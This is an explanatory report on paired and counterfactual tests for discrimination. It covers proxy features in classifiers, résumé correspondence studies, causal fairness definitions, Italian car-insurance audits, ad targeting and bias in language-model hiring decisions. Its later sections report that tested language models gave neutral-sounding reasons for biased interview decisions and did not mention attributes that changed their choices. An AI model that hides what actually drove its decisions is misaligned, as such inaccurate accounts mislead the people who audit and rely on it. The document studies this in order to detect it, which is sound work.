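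Experiments by Ceccon and colleagues show how large the remaining disparity can be. Their classifiers use only unprotected features, so they cannot have incoherent pairs for the protected attribute. In some runs, Ceccon and colleagues made the training data unfair by changing 20% or all of the disadvantaged group's favourable labels to unfavourable ones. The gap in the table below covers only people whose original label was favourable. It is the percentage of them classified favourably in the advantaged group minus the percentage in the disadvantaged group, in percentage points.

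| Data and attribute | Proxy strength (AUC) | Gap, original labels | Gap, 20% changed | Gap, all changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census, marital status | 0.99 | 36 | 43 | 63 |
| Crime rates, ethnicity | 0.98 | 33 | 39 | 67 |
| Census, sex | 0.93 | 8 | 21 | 55 |
| German Credit, age | 0.79 | 7 | 10 | 25 |
| Reoffending (COMPAS), ethnicity | 0.69 | 17 | 21 | 15 |
| Employment, ethnicity | 0.68 | 5 | 5 | 9 |

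The changed labels widened the gap in success rates most where other features were strong proxies for the protected attribute. In the census data, the other features reveal sex so well that a classifier trained on the unfair labels can learn to give women lower scores without receiving sex as an input. In the employment data, the classifier cannot distinguish the groups as well, so the changed labels also lower the advantaged group's success rate, and the gap stays small.

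Removing the protected attribute can even bring back a disparity in approval rates. The income lender with two thresholds had equal approval rates, but at least 15% of its pairs were incoherent. If it ignores the applicant's group and goes back to a single threshold of €30,000, the incoherent pairs disappear and the approval rates return to 60% and 30%.

A provider could also remove the proxies. When Ceccon and colleagues removed the features most correlated with sex one by one, the changed labels had less effect. But proxies may also contain useful information. In census data from California, Sharma found that very low educational attainment was a proxy for belonging to the category "some other race". Removing education reduced the AUC of an income classifier from 0.896 to 0.887. Sharma's alternative is to adjust the feature using the other inputs so that it reveals less about the group.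 With one type of adjustment, the classifier kept between 51% and 89% of the accuracy that education had added, and it kept less the more the adjustment weakened the proxy. The adjustment weakens only that one proxy, so the inputs together may still reveal the group.

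## What if the protected attribute is not a separate input?

A loan form may have a box for age or sex that a tester can change directly. A CV, a photograph or a personal letter has no box for race, so the tester has to change something that suggests the protected attribute, such as a first name, a pronoun or membership of a club. The definition of an incoherent pair still applies if she treats this signal as the protected part of the input. For example, two CVs that are identical except for the names Emily and Lakisha form an incoherent pair if a program invites one applicant and rejects the other. The pair proves that the decision depends on the name, but showing that it depends on race requires a further argument, because names also carry other information.

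Adding a signal can also change the rest of the text by accident. A language model that writes each CV in one go might make the applicant seem more or less qualified while adding the signal. In *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026), most of whom work for the staffing company ManpowerGroup, try to prevent this by having models write CVs in two stages. The models first write a version with no hint of identity, then copies that each add one signal of sex, age, place of residence, language or disability.

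### A test of human employers

Researchers who study human employers faced this problem long before software screened CVs. In a correspondence study, they send out fictitious applications that signal different groups and count the replies. For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) answered more than 1,300 job advertisements in Boston and Chicago newspapers between July 2001 and May 2002. The jobs were in sales, administration, clerical work and customer service. For most advertisements they sent four CVs, two stronger and two weaker. They gave one stronger and one weaker CV, chosen at random, names distinctive of Black Americans, and gave the others names distinctive of white Americans.

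They took the names from Massachusetts birth certificates from 1974 to 1979, then asked 30 people in public places in Chicago about each one. They dropped names that people did not link to the expected race, such as Maurice and Jerome, which are distinctively Black in the birth records but which many people do not perceive that way. The two economists preferred names to membership of a minority organisation because they felt membership would convey even more besides race.

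Employers called back 9.65% of the 2,435 applicants with white names and 6.45% of the 2,435 with Black names. An applicant with a white name therefore had to answer about 10 advertisements to get one callback, and an applicant with a Black name about 15. The difference was as large as the effect of eight extra years of experience.

Nobody got a callback from 1,103 of the 1,323 advertisements. Among the rest, 111 employers called back more applicants with white names and 46 called back more with Black names. If employers had been equally likely to favour either group, the probability of a split this uneven would have been less than one in a million. Yet the study cannot show that any particular employer discriminated, because the four CVs sent to each employer differed in more than their names, and random assignment balances these differences only over many employers. An employer who received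 the same CV under two names would probably notice, but a tester can usually send a program the same CV twice and change only the name. She can then check whether the name changed a single decision, whereas Bertrand and Mullainathan could measure only its average effect.

### What else a name signals

Employers may have reacted to social class, since a name like Latoya or Tyrone might suggest a poor family as well as a Black one. To check this, Bertrand and Mullainathan looked up how many mothers of Massachusetts babies with each name had at least finished high school.

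| Names | Mothers' education, names used | Mothers' education, whole group | Rank correlation with callbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| White women | 91.7% | 83.9% | −0.32 |
| Black women | 61.0% | 70.2% | −0.38 |
| White men | 91.7% | 83.5% | −0.03 |
| Black men | 66.7% | 68.9% | −0.60 |

The white names came from better-educated families than the white average, and the Black names from less-educated families than the Black average. If class explained the results, names with better-educated mothers should have received more callbacks within each of the four groups. The correlation between mothers' education and callbacks was negative in all four, and Bertrand and Mullainathan concluded that they had little evidence for the class explanation.

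This test is weak, however. Each group had only eight or nine names with usable data, so a correlation would have had to reach about 0.7 to be statistically significant. Other signals may also have hidden an effect of class. Aisha had the best-educated mothers and the lowest callback rate (2.2%) among the Black women's names, as did Rasheed (3.0%) among the Black men's names. Both are Arabic names, which some employers may have read as Muslim. Comparing Black names with white ones can't separate the effect of class from that of race either, because every white name in the study had better-educated mothers than every Black name.

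Their evidence from addresses is more useful. They assigned addresses at random, and applicants with addresses in wealthier neighbourhoods got more callbacks. If the Black names had mainly suggested poverty, such an address should have helped applicants with those names more than the others, but it did not.

Choosing Black names from better-educated families would not solve the problem. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) cites Gaddis's finding that people perceive such names as less strongly racialised. A weaker signal makes discrimination harder to detect, as *Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs* (2026) notes about its own audit of employers. If only 70% of employers recognise a name as Black, and the others treat it like a white name, a true gap of 5 percentage points will appear as 3.5.

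A tester can instead vary class separately. She might write four versions of each CV, pairing each name once with a scholarship for students from poor families and once with membership of a sailing club. If the name still makes a difference on the sailing-club CVs, poverty is a less likely explanation. *Analysis and sample-size determination for 2ᴷ audit experiments with binary response* (2025) develops the statistics for such designs. With K signals that each have two values, there are 2ᴷ versions of every application, so five signals require 32.

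Programs may also interpret the same name differently, with one inferring both race and class and another only race. *AgentFairBench* (2026) asked several language models what they inferred from names. All of them recognised the intended race. One model rated 93% of the Black names as lower in status, but Qwen, a Chinese model, rated none of them that way. The models were given only the names, and a complete CV might change their answers.

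### Two questions about one applicant

Suppose Claire graduated ten years ago and has eight years of work experience, because she spent two years at home with small children. A program invites every applicant who has at least nine years of experience, so it rejects her. To see what would happen if only Claire's sex changed, a tester replaces the name and pronouns but leaves the career gap in place. The program rejects the application again.

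She could also ask what would happen if everything that Claire's sex had influenced changed with it. As a man, Claire might have worked without a break and would now have ten years of experience. The program would then have invited her. For race, the tester might also have to change the applicant's school and postcode, because segregation can influence both.

A different program adds two years to every woman's experience to make up for career breaks, then applies the same threshold. The two programs give these answers:

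| Program | Claire, 8 years | Man, 8 years | Man, 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores sex | reject | reject | invite |
| Adds two years for women | invite | reject | invite |

The program that ignores sex has no incoherent pairs, but it would have treated Claire better if she had been a man with an unbroken career. The program that adds two years gives Claire the same answer it would have given that man, but it has an incoherent pair because it rejects a man with Claire's CV. So a program can pass the test for either question and fail the test for the other.

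### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017) turned the question about a different life into a formal requirement in *Counterfactual Fairness*. Let A be the protected attribute, X a person's other features, U the background factors that A does not influence, and Ŷ the label. For a person with X = x and A = a, a counterfactually fair classifier satisfies

P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

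for every label y and every other value a′ of the attribute. The subscript A←a′ means that we set the attribute to a′ and recalculate everything it influences. The definition uses probabilities because a person's features seldom determine her background factors exactly.

Suppose being a woman reduces a person's experience by two years, so that a man has u years and a woman has u − 2. Claire has eight years, so u is 10. We set her sex to male and recalculate her experience, which becomes ten years. We then run the program on the new profile and compare its label with the label for her original profile.

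Yashwant and colleagues write that this definition corresponds almost directly to pairs of CVs that differ in one signal, but that is true only if the protected attribute has influenced nothing else in the CV. Changing the name on Claire's CV produces the CV of a man with eight years of experience, while counterfactual fairness requires the CV of a man with ten.

To apply the definition, a tester needs a causal model, which specifies which features influence which others and by how much. She can estimate some of the numbers from records that include the protected attribute, but several models usually fit the same records. If being a woman had reduced Claire's experience by only half a year instead of two years, the counterfactual man would have 8.5 years of experience. The program that ignores sex would reject him too, so it would pass the test for Claire. Some versions of the definition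 count only certain causal paths as unfair, such as the effect of sex through career breaks but not through the choice of degree. *Beneath every application of causal inference to ML* (2023) points out that these versions also depend on an assumed causal model.

### Comparing Claire with other applicants

Auditors can look for discrimination in records of past decisions, without inventing any applicants. In *k-NN as an Implementation of Situation Testing for Discrimination Discovery and Prevention*, Luong, Ruggieri and Turini (2011) take a fixed number of the complainant's nearest neighbours in her own group and the same number in the other group, and compare the refusal rates. If an employer rejected four of the five women most like Claire but only one of the five most similar men, the difference is 60 percentage points. They count a difference above a chosen threshold as evidence of discrimination.

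This method needs no access to the program, but it needs many records that include both the decision and the protected attribute, and a measure of how similar two people are. The neighbours may also differ in something that the records leave out. For the program that ignores sex, the method will usually find nothing, because the program also rejected men with about eight years of experience.

In *Counterfactual Situation Testing*, Alvarez and Ruggieri (2023) still look for women similar to Claire as she is, but for men similar to the man she would have been. Under the same causal model as before, these men have about ten years of experience, and the program invited them. The method now reports a large difference. It needs a causal model as well as the records and the similarity measure, so its result depends on the assumed disadvantage of being a woman.

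FlipTest, which Emily Black, Samuel Yeom and Matt Fredrikson introduced in 2020, needs no causal model. It uses optimal transport to pair people from two groups so that the total distance between partners is as small as possible. Suppose there are three women with 5, 8 and 11 years of experience and three men with 7, 10 and 13. Claire has 8 years, and the man most similar to her has 7, but pairing them would increase the total distance. The best pairing matches 5 with 7, 8 with 10 and 11 with 13. The program that ignores sex gives the same label to both members of the first and last pairs, but it rejects Claire and invites her partner. She is therefore in the flipset, FlipTest's term for the people whose label differs from their partner's.

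Besides black-box access, FlipTest needs a representative sample of both groups and a measure of distance. Its designers also train a neural network to generate an approximate partner for each person, so a partner need not be a real applicant. Claire's partner is not necessarily the man she would have been, because the pairing depends on who else is in the sample. A flip shows that the program treats people at corresponding positions in the two groups differently, but it does not prove that the program responds to sex. In this example, we know that it doesn't.

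### Can race change while everything else stays the same?

The phrase "differs only in race" assumes that a person's race can change on its own. Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, argues that it cannot. Most academics and judges say they accept that race is a social construction, meaning that racial categories come from a history of slavery, colonisation and segregation rather than from biology. If so, she argues, race cannot be separated from a person's qualifications, because it affects what those qualifications mean.

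In Kohler-Hausmann's example, a researcher puts the same high-school diploma on a Black applicant's CV and a white applicant's. Because segregation and neglect have left many Black neighbourhoods with worse schools, an employer may value the Black applicant's diploma less. The researcher could name a well-known, mostly white school instead, but the employer might then make other assumptions about a Black student who went there. An integrated school would be an odd choice in a city that has hardly any. Test scores have the same problem, because they reflect the environments people grew up in. She concludes that there is no race-neutral way to present a credential.

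She still considers studies like Bertrand and Mullainathan's valuable, but in her view they are evidence of discrimination because many people believe that these particular applicants deserve the same treatment, not because they isolate an effect of race alone. Rejecting applicants because they are Black is a different kind of wrong from rejecting them because they have freckles, which would be an odd personal taste. Explaining the difference requires an account of what being Black means in society.

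The same objection applies to sex. *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) discusses graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. The university accepted 44% of the men who applied and 35% of the women, but the gap disappeared within departments. The overall gap arose because women applied more often to departments that were hard to get into. A standard causal analysis treats sex and choice of department as separate causes of admission, and estimates what would happen if sex changed and the department did not. This requires modularity, which means that one can alter each causal link without altering the others.

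Hu and Kohler-Hausmann deny that sex and its supposed effects are separate in this way. They compare sex to being Catholic. Belief in the resurrection and attendance at Mass are part of what Catholicism is, not effects of a separate property of being Catholic. Individual Catholics can stop going to Mass, but if the whole religion replaced Mass with something else, the word "Catholic" would change its meaning. Likewise, they argue, the association of mathematics with men is part of what sex means in our society, so a model that removes this association and leaves sex otherwise unchanged no longer describes sex as we know it.

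This objection is most damaging to counterfactual fairness, which requires an equation for how a person's whole life would have differed. An incoherent-pair test can be run without modeling a different life.

### Testing the response to a signal

A tester can replace "Emily" with "Lakisha" in a file and run the program on both versions. If the label changes, the program depends on the name, regardless of what race is. The objection concerns the further inference that the program depends on race.

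Weinberger's *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination* (2023) defends that step. He separates two ways race can affect hiring. Earlier discrimination may have kept an applicant from gaining qualifications, and the employer may react directly to the applicant's race. Changing the name while holding the qualifications fixed tests only the direct reaction. The test works because employers treat names as reliable signals of race, even though the experimenter assigned them at random. Weinberger accepts that causal analysis alone cannot settle what counts as a signal for race, which also depends on sociological and moral questions.

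Other researchers say that such experiments change only the employer's perception of race. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, reply that this perception may include beliefs about income or criminal record. If it does, a researcher who gives both applicants the same income removes part of the effect she wants to measure. She may have good reasons, but they concern which treatment is fair, and she should state and defend them. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann do not claim that empirical tests of discrimination are impossible.

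In Bertrand and Mullainathan's results, the same credentials may have counted for less under a Black name. A stronger CV raised the callback rate from 8.50% to 10.79% for white names, but only from 6.19% to 6.70% for Black names. This is weak evidence, because the difference between the increases is not statistically significant (p ≈ 0.25). A tester can look for the same pattern in a program by changing the name and the credential separately and together.

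In *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025) try to reconcile causal tests with the view that race consists partly of social facts. They compare race to colour. Suppose a bird has learned to peck at anything red. Changing a red object to blue also changes its exact shade, but the bird still pecks because the object is red, since crimson and scarlet have the same effect. Similarly, race can be a cause if different ways of changing it have roughly the same effect.

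A tester can check this condition. She might change "Greg" to "Jamal" in some CVs, and in others change Harvard to Howard, a historically Black university. If the name changes 1% of decisions and the university 10%, no single number is "the effect of race", and she should report both. (The two universities also differ in prestige, so this change has the same weakness as a name that signals class.)

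Deciding what to hold fixed still requires judgement. Mossé and colleagues imagine a test in which a male actor and a female actor attend job interviews, both wearing skirts and make-up. Only their gender differs, but critics could object that norms about clothing are part of gender, so the actors should have dressed differently.

### What a regulator would hold fixed

Chockler and Halpern make this judgement an explicit part of their test. A bank's system is fair if changing the protected attributes never changes the decision while the inputs the regulator has allowed are held fixed. Any other inputs that the bank calculates from the protected attributes change with them. Unlike counterfactual fairness, the test requires the same decision for each applicant, not just the same probability.

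In one example, a bank's system sets "salary" to low for women and high for men. It grants a loan if the amount is low or the salary is high. A woman who asks for a large loan is therefore refused, but would get it if her sex were changed. If the regulator allows salary as an input, the test holds it at "low" while changing her sex, so the decision stays the same and the system counts as fair.

Allowing an input can also make a fair system unfair. Suppose the system also sets "impulsivity" to low for women and high for men, and grants a loan if salary is high or impulsivity is low. Everybody gets a loan, so the system is fair if no inputs are allowed. If salary is allowed, the test keeps a woman's salary at "low" while changing her sex. Her impulsivity becomes "high", so she no longer gets the loan and the system fails the test.

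The regulator also has to check where the inputs come from. Chockler and Halpern describe a bank that converts salaries into its own currency unit and hides the applicant's sex in the last digit, so that 87,325 becomes 87,320 for a man and 87,321 for a woman. If the regulator allowed salary as an input without examining the conversion, her test would hold this digit fixed and miss the discrimination. She should also rerun past applications using only the inputs the bank declared. If the results differ from the bank's original decisions, the bank may be using undeclared inputs.

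Checking every possible applicant is co-NP-complete, which means no known method is fast in all cases. Checking one applicant is much easier. If the protected attributes are sex, with two values, and ethnicity, with five, the regulator needs to compare only ten versions of that applicant. Chockler and Halpern therefore suggest testing a large sample of real applicants.

Chockler and Halpern's test would leave Claire's career gap unchanged, because the program reads the gap from her CV and does not calculate it from her sex. The separate check for proxies could flag the gap, unless the regulator has allowed it. The regulator faces the same choice in an example from Kleinberg and colleagues, in which a state government prefers graduates of prestigious universities because they have done best in the past, which puts Black applicants at a disadvantage. Chockler and Halpern let the regulator decide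 whether the government may use university rank, and expect that people who disagree might challenge the decision in court.

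## What have paired tests found in online services and language models?

Paired tests have shown that some Italian car insurers usually charge drivers more if they were born outside Italy. They have also shown that several language models are slightly more likely to invite an applicant to interview if the CV suggests the applicant is a woman or Black. The insurance results come from a website that real customers use, but in the hiring experiments researchers wrote the instructions to the model, so those results are weaker evidence about any employer's software.

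### Birthplace and the price of car insurance

Italian insurance comparison websites ask drivers for their sex and place of birth, along with details such as age, address and claims history, and list quotes from several insurers. Sex and birthplace are separate fields, so a tester can change either one without changing the rest of the form. EU rules forbid insurers from setting premiums by sex, and in 2014 Italy's insurance regulator asked insurers to stop considering country of birth.

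The website returns prices instead of labels, so a pair conflicts if the two prices differ. Prices can also change between two queries for unrelated reasons, so researchers have treated differences of up to €5 as ties and sent some identical queries to measure this noise.

Rondina, Vetrò and colleagues (2025), in *Testing software for non-discrimination*, sent 7,680 queries to one of these websites in January 2024. They tested every combination of ten features, including marital status, education, type of car and yearly mileage. The queries form 3,840 pairs that differ only in sex, and 1,536 pairs for each comparison between Milan and another birthplace. In the table, a positive number means the changed profile paid more.

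| Change to the profile | Pairs within €5, cheapest quote | Median change, cheapest quote | Median change, average of five cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman instead of man | 89% | €0 | €0 |
| Born in Rome instead of Milan | 25% | +€8 | +€2 |
| Born in Naples instead of Milan | 10% | +€29 | +€113 |
| Born in China instead of Milan | 10% | +€103 | +€128 |
| Born in Morocco instead of Milan | 0% | +€125 | +€252 |
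| No change (identical queries) | 98% | €0 | €0 |

Changing the birthplace moved the cheapest quote by more than €5 in at least 75% of pairs, compared with 2% of identical queries. The change sometimes favored foreign-born drivers. In one pair in twenty, the cheapest quote for the driver born in Morocco was at least €255 lower than for the driver born in Milan.

The medians are more reliable here than the averages. The cheapest quotes for identical queries differed by €7 on average, but 98% of them matched, so the few that differed must have done so by about €300 on average. A few differences that large could also explain the average gap of €4 between women and men. The average surcharge for drivers born in Morocco is €200 in the article's text, but in its tables it is €148 for the cheapest quote and €371 for the average of the five cheapest.

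This audit's main weakness is that it covers only one comparison website. The site blocked automatic queries, so Rondina and colleagues dropped some values they had hoped to test and collected part of the data by hand.

Their audit repeats an earlier one by Fabris, Mishler and colleagues, *Algorithmic Audit of Italian Car Insurance* (2021). In July 2020, Fabris and colleagues collected 19,608 quotes from nine companies for 2,160 driver profiles. They queried the profiles in blocks of 12 that differed only in sex or birthplace, in random order and usually within one browser session, so that slow price changes would have little effect on any pair. They meant to repeat each block's first query at the end as a control, but because of a design mistake they did this for only 71 of the 180 blocks.

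The two audits share only a few comparisons. Based on the average of the five cheapest quotes, the median surcharge for being born in Naples instead of Milan rose from €53 to €113, while the share of male-female pairs within €5 of each other rose from 39% to 78%. Insurers may have changed their pricing, but these figures do not establish a trend because the profiles also changed. For example, the later audit left out 18-year-olds and residents of Rome and added unemployed and widowed drivers.

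The 2020 audit is more informative about why birthplace affects quotes. One insurer had told Italy's anti-discrimination office that it used birthplace as a sign of where a driver had learned to drive. Fabris and colleagues tested this explanation with 288 queries on another insurer's own website, which also asked when the driver had arrived in Italy. They entered a date two years before the driver got a licence, which suggested that the driver had learned in Italy. Drivers born in Ghana or Laos were still quoted a median of €213 more than drivers born in Milan, and in one pair in twenty the surcharge was at least €1,116. Only 69 citizens of Laos lived in Italy at the time, too few for the company to have estimated their accident risk from its own records. Because these quotes came directly from the insurer, the comparison website is unlikely to have caused the surcharge.

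The median price difference between men and women in 2020 was zero, but prices still depended on sex. The average of the five cheapest quotes differed by more than €5 in 61% of male-female pairs, compared with 11% of identical pairs. Some differences favoured women and others favoured men, so a tester who checked only the median would have missed them.

Some of the largest price differences arose because an insurer quoted only one person in the pair. Fabris and colleagues looked at the 5% of male-female pairs in which the woman's cheapest quote exceeded the man's by the most. In 84% of them, the company with the man's cheapest quote did not appear on the woman's results page. Chance may explain some of these absences, because the number of quotes also differed by one in 17% of identical pairs. But a tester who compares prices only from companies that quoted both people will miss this effect.

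Four of the nine companies appeared to use neither sex nor birthplace, so the results do not apply to every Italian insurer. This also suggests that a company can price car insurance without these attributes.

### A different result in Ireland

In *Pricing risk*, Byrne (2024) collected nearly 40,000 quotes from the websites of ten Irish insurers. The test varied drivers' age, occupation, driving history and location, and used names to suggest sex and ethnicity. Byrne found no gap between quotes for men and women, and no significant difference between quotes for different names in the same location. Quotes were higher in places with more crime, deprivation and ethnic diversity. According to Byrne, the charity Citizens Advice had reported a similar pattern in 2022.

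The finding on sex is consistent with the Italian audits. Byrne used a statistical model to compare average quotes, and in Italy, too, neither sex paid systematically more, although individual quotes often depended on sex. The Irish averages therefore don't rule out that insurers use sex to set individual quotes.

The Italian and Irish tests signalled ethnicity differently. Italian forms ask for the driver's birthplace, which an insurer can use directly in its pricing formula. An Irish insurer needs the driver's name for the contract but might never use it to set the price. Prices were also higher in ethnically diverse places, where location may be a proxy for ethnicity, but the comparison of names holds location fixed and so does not test for this effect. Byrne's short conference paper gives no margins of error for the comparisons of names or sexes, so readers cannot tell how small a gap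 the test could have detected.

### Job advertisements for men and women

Online advertising systems are harder to test with exact pairs because the advertisements change constantly and one simulated user can affect what another sees. In *Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings* (2014), Datta, Tschantz and Datta therefore compared groups of browsers that differed in one setting.

The AdFisher program ran 1,000 simulated browsers in blocks of ten. It set half of them to "female" and half to "male" in Google's advertising settings. All of them visited the same 100 employment websites, then together collected about 43,000 advertisements from the Times of India's website. AdFisher used 900 of the browsers to learn which advertisements distinguished the two groups, then guessed the sex setting of the other 100 with 93% accuracy. The researchers shuffled the sex labels within the blocks a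 million times and found that chance would almost never produce such accurate guesses.

The clearest difference was in two advertisements from a career-coaching service for jobs paying more than $200,000. The "male" browsers received them 1,852 times (8.6% of the advertisements they saw), and the "female" browsers received them 318 times (1.5%).

This experiment, from May 2014, was the only one of five on sex to find a statistically significant difference. When Datta and colleagues repeated it in July, the two advertisements appeared only 48 times, always to "male" browsers, and AdFisher predicted the sex setting correctly just 55% of the time. The finding therefore depended heavily on one advertiser's campaign.

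The researchers also could not determine who was responsible. The advertiser might have asked for a male audience, or Google's software might have learned to show the advertisement to men more often. Showing one advertisement does not rule out showing another, so a single pair of browsers that received different advertisements would prove little.

Another AdFisher experiment showed why it is difficult to hold everything else fixed. Browsers that had visited websites about substance abuse received 3,309 advertisements for a rehabilitation centre, while browsers that had not visited them received none, but Google's settings page listed no interests for either group. A tester who used that page to check that two profiles matched would have missed the difference in browsing history that changed the advertisements.

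### Realistic hiring prompts

Early tests of language models gave them short, artificial hiring decisions. Two 2023 studies, one by Tamkin and colleagues and one by Veldanda and colleagues, found that telling a model not to discriminate removed most of the differences by race and sex. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested whether this still worked when the prompt (the text given to the model) looked more like a real employer's.

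The tests reused materials from earlier studies, including 111 real CVs from information technology, and changed the names or other signals of race and sex. The model decided whether to interview each candidate. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias, and each result is an average over all four. The realistic versions added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from a public careers page, such as Meta's or General Motors'. Some of these versions also told the model to accept only candidates in the top 10%.

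The models showed very little bias with the simple prompts, but with the realistic ones interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, consistently favouring Black candidates over white ones and women over men. The models included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and several with public weights. Asking a model to reason in writing before it answered did not expose the bias, because the model gave neutral-sounding reasons for its decisions.

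Karvonen and Marks report that combinations of details changed the bias unpredictably, so a tester who finds no gap with one company description cannot assume that another will give the same result. The study was also limited to CVs from a single industry.

In another experiment, they removed the names and added a line about membership of a college's alumni network. Howard and Morehouse, two historically Black institutions, signalled a Black candidate, while Georgetown and Emory signalled a white one. This was enough to bring out a bias. The colleges also differ in prestige, so Karvonen and Marks looked for evidence inside the models whose weights they could access. Their method has three steps:

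1. Run a model on a separate set of artificial examples and average its internal activity for each racial group.
2. Use the difference between the averages to find a direction that represents race in the model's internal activity.
3. When the model makes a new decision, shift its activity along that direction to the midpoint between the groups.

This substantially reduced the bias in the college experiment, which suggests that the models were reacting to race and not only to prestige. The evidence is not conclusive, because a direction learned from racial groups may also capture other things that the model associates with race. The method was applied to both race and sex, and it kept the remaining bias below 2.5% in every scenario tested. A provider could use it to correct a model, but a tester with black-box access could not.

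### Influences that models do not mention

Arcuschin and colleagues automated the search for such biases, including ones nobody had thought to test. For their hiring experiment, they used 1,336 combinations of a CV and a job description from Karvonen and Marks's dataset. They gave 30 of these to a language model to generate a list of attributes that might influence a decision. They then tested each attribute on seven models with pairs of applications, as in their loan experiment. They kept an attribute only if it passed McNemar's test, with a stricter threshold to account for the number of attributes tried, and if it was cited in no more than 30% of the model's responses where the decision changed.

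All 22 effects they found for sex and race in hiring favoured women or Black applicants. The table gives the gaps in acceptance rates in percentage points. A range means they tested the same attribute in several ways, for example by changing pronouns in one test and first names in another.

| Model | Advantage for women | Advantage for Black applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | – | 3.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 5.0 | – |
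| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.9 | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.8–3.0 | 2.8–3.4 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | – | 2.7–3.1 |
| QwQ-32B | 3.1–3.7 | 3.5–5.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.8–5.1 | 3.0–3.7 |

Most dashes across the three tasks mark attributes that the model mentioned too often for their effect to count as hidden, so a dash does not show that the model ignored the attribute. The published table describes these attributes as having significant effects, but the procedure in the paper removes them before the significance test, so it is unclear how many of them changed decisions.

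The gaps are also net figures, so the rates of incoherent pairs may be higher. Because each version of an application received only one response, the evidence is that more pairs conflict in one direction than in the other, not the result of any single pair.

The true effects may be somewhat smaller than these figures, because Arcuschin and colleagues report only effects that reached significance and stopped some tests early when the evidence looked strong. Both practices favour estimates that happened to come out high. The 22 effects are also not independent, because many come from testing the same model on the same CVs.

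A third of the biases detected across the three tasks have 95% confidence intervals that include zero, even though each passed a stricter significance test. This is probably because the intervals ignore the pairing. Suppose a model accepts about half of all applicants and shows a gap of 3 points. An interval calculated as if the 1,336 pairs were two unrelated groups would extend about 3.8 points either side of that estimate, so it would include zero. If the gap came from 50 pairs that conflicted in one direction and 10 in the other, an interval that used the pairing would run only from about 1.9 to 4.1 points.

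The search also found influences that nobody had specified in advance. QwQ-32B's acceptance rate was 4.0 percentage points higher when applicants' CVs showed greater ability in Spanish, though the model usually didn't cite this as a reason. Whether this is a fault depends on the job, since Spanish may be a useful qualification. Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" only to mean a systematic effect on decisions, and leave it to others to judge whether the effect is unfair.

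### Two tests of applicant-tracking systems

Two papers from August 2026 apply paired tests to applicant tracking software, which employers use to sort applications. Neither paper tests a product on the market.

Yashwant and colleagues built a common type of ranking program, which converts each CV and job description into a list of numbers and ranks the CVs by how similar their numbers are to the job's. For each of five jobs, they ranked 100 invented applicants, each with a neutral CV and nine variants containing different signals of identity, for a total of 5,000 CVs. Depending on the variant, 1.6% to 3.2% of applicants moved into or out of the top ten, which was below the 5% limit the researchers had set for passing.

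These percentages look small because most of the 100 applicants were never close to the top ten. Each variant has 500 applicants and 50 places on shortlists. A rate of 3.2% means that 16 applicants changed status. Eight joined a shortlist and eight dropped off, so 16% of the shortlisted applicants lost their places. At the 5% limit, a quarter of the shortlist could change and the program would still pass.

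A more serious problem with the design is that the program ranks each variant's CVs separately. If it lowered every woman's similarity score by the same amount, the order among the women would stay the same, so their shortlist would match the men's and the crossing rate would be zero. Yet if men and women applied together, that penalty might keep every woman off the shortlist.

A uniform penalty would show up only in the scores themselves. The average score rose slightly in all nine variants, by 0.0013 to 0.0074 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is some evidence against such a penalty, but without the spread of the scores we cannot tell how many places in the ranking a change of 0.0074 corresponds to.

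Every variant in the paper's list changes between two and four traits, although the paper describes each as changing only one, so the crossings cannot be attributed to any one trait. For example, the variant with the largest increase in scores describes older women with a disability. Some variants also add English or Arabic, which an employer might reasonably value.

Noise is another possible explanation. A language model rewrote each CV to add the signals, and any rewriting might move a few applicants up or down the ranking. To measure this, a tester could write a second neutral version of every CV and compare the two neutral rankings. Yashwant and colleagues compare the neutral ranking only with itself, which guarantees perfect agreement. They present their results as a worked example from a single run and have not released the data.

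Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, tested a simple statistical model trained on US census data, treating a predicted income above $50,000 as a decision to advance a job applicant. Barach changed sex, race and age together to a common baseline, kept education, working hours and type of employer fixed, and compared the decisions before and after the change. Testing 14,653 people took two queries each, or about 29,000 in total.

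The decision changed for 8.0% of people. The model advanced 7.1% whom it would have rejected with the baseline values, and rejected 0.9% whom it would have advanced with them. Since it advanced 12.8% of people in total, more than half of its favourable decisions depended on the protected attributes.

This result is puzzling because Barach describes the baseline as the privileged group for every attribute. Giving everyone the values that the model favours could not turn an acceptance into a rejection, so the model must penalise at least one of the baseline values. Age is a likely candidate, because Barach classes people of 40 and over as disadvantaged, although they tend to earn more than younger people. Changing one attribute at a time could show whether age is responsible.

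Barach also ran the test on 1,584 records from COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending, changing only race. The decision changed for 2.7% of people, nearly all of whom would have received a better assessment with the baseline value for race.

The paper recommends that human reviewers start with the people whose scores changed most, and reports that the first 5% of such a list includes 55% of those wrongly rejected in the census experiment. But the two queries already identify everyone wrongly rejected, so reviewers could go straight to that 0.9%.

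### Why the results differ

These tests measure different things, so their percentages are not directly comparable. The table includes Bertrand and Mullainathan's study of human employers for comparison.

| Test | Signal | What the figure measures | Result | Group favoured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bertrand and Mullainathan, human employers | Names | Gap in callback rates | 3.2 points | White names |
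| Karvonen and Marks, realistic prompts | Names and other cues | Gap in interview rates | Up to 12 points | Women, Black candidates |
| Arcuschin and colleagues, hiring | Names, pronouns and labels | Gap in interview rates | 2.7–5.1 points | Women, Black candidates |
| Yashwant and colleagues | Several traits at once | Applicants who crossed the top-ten line | 1.6–3.2% | The measure cannot show this |
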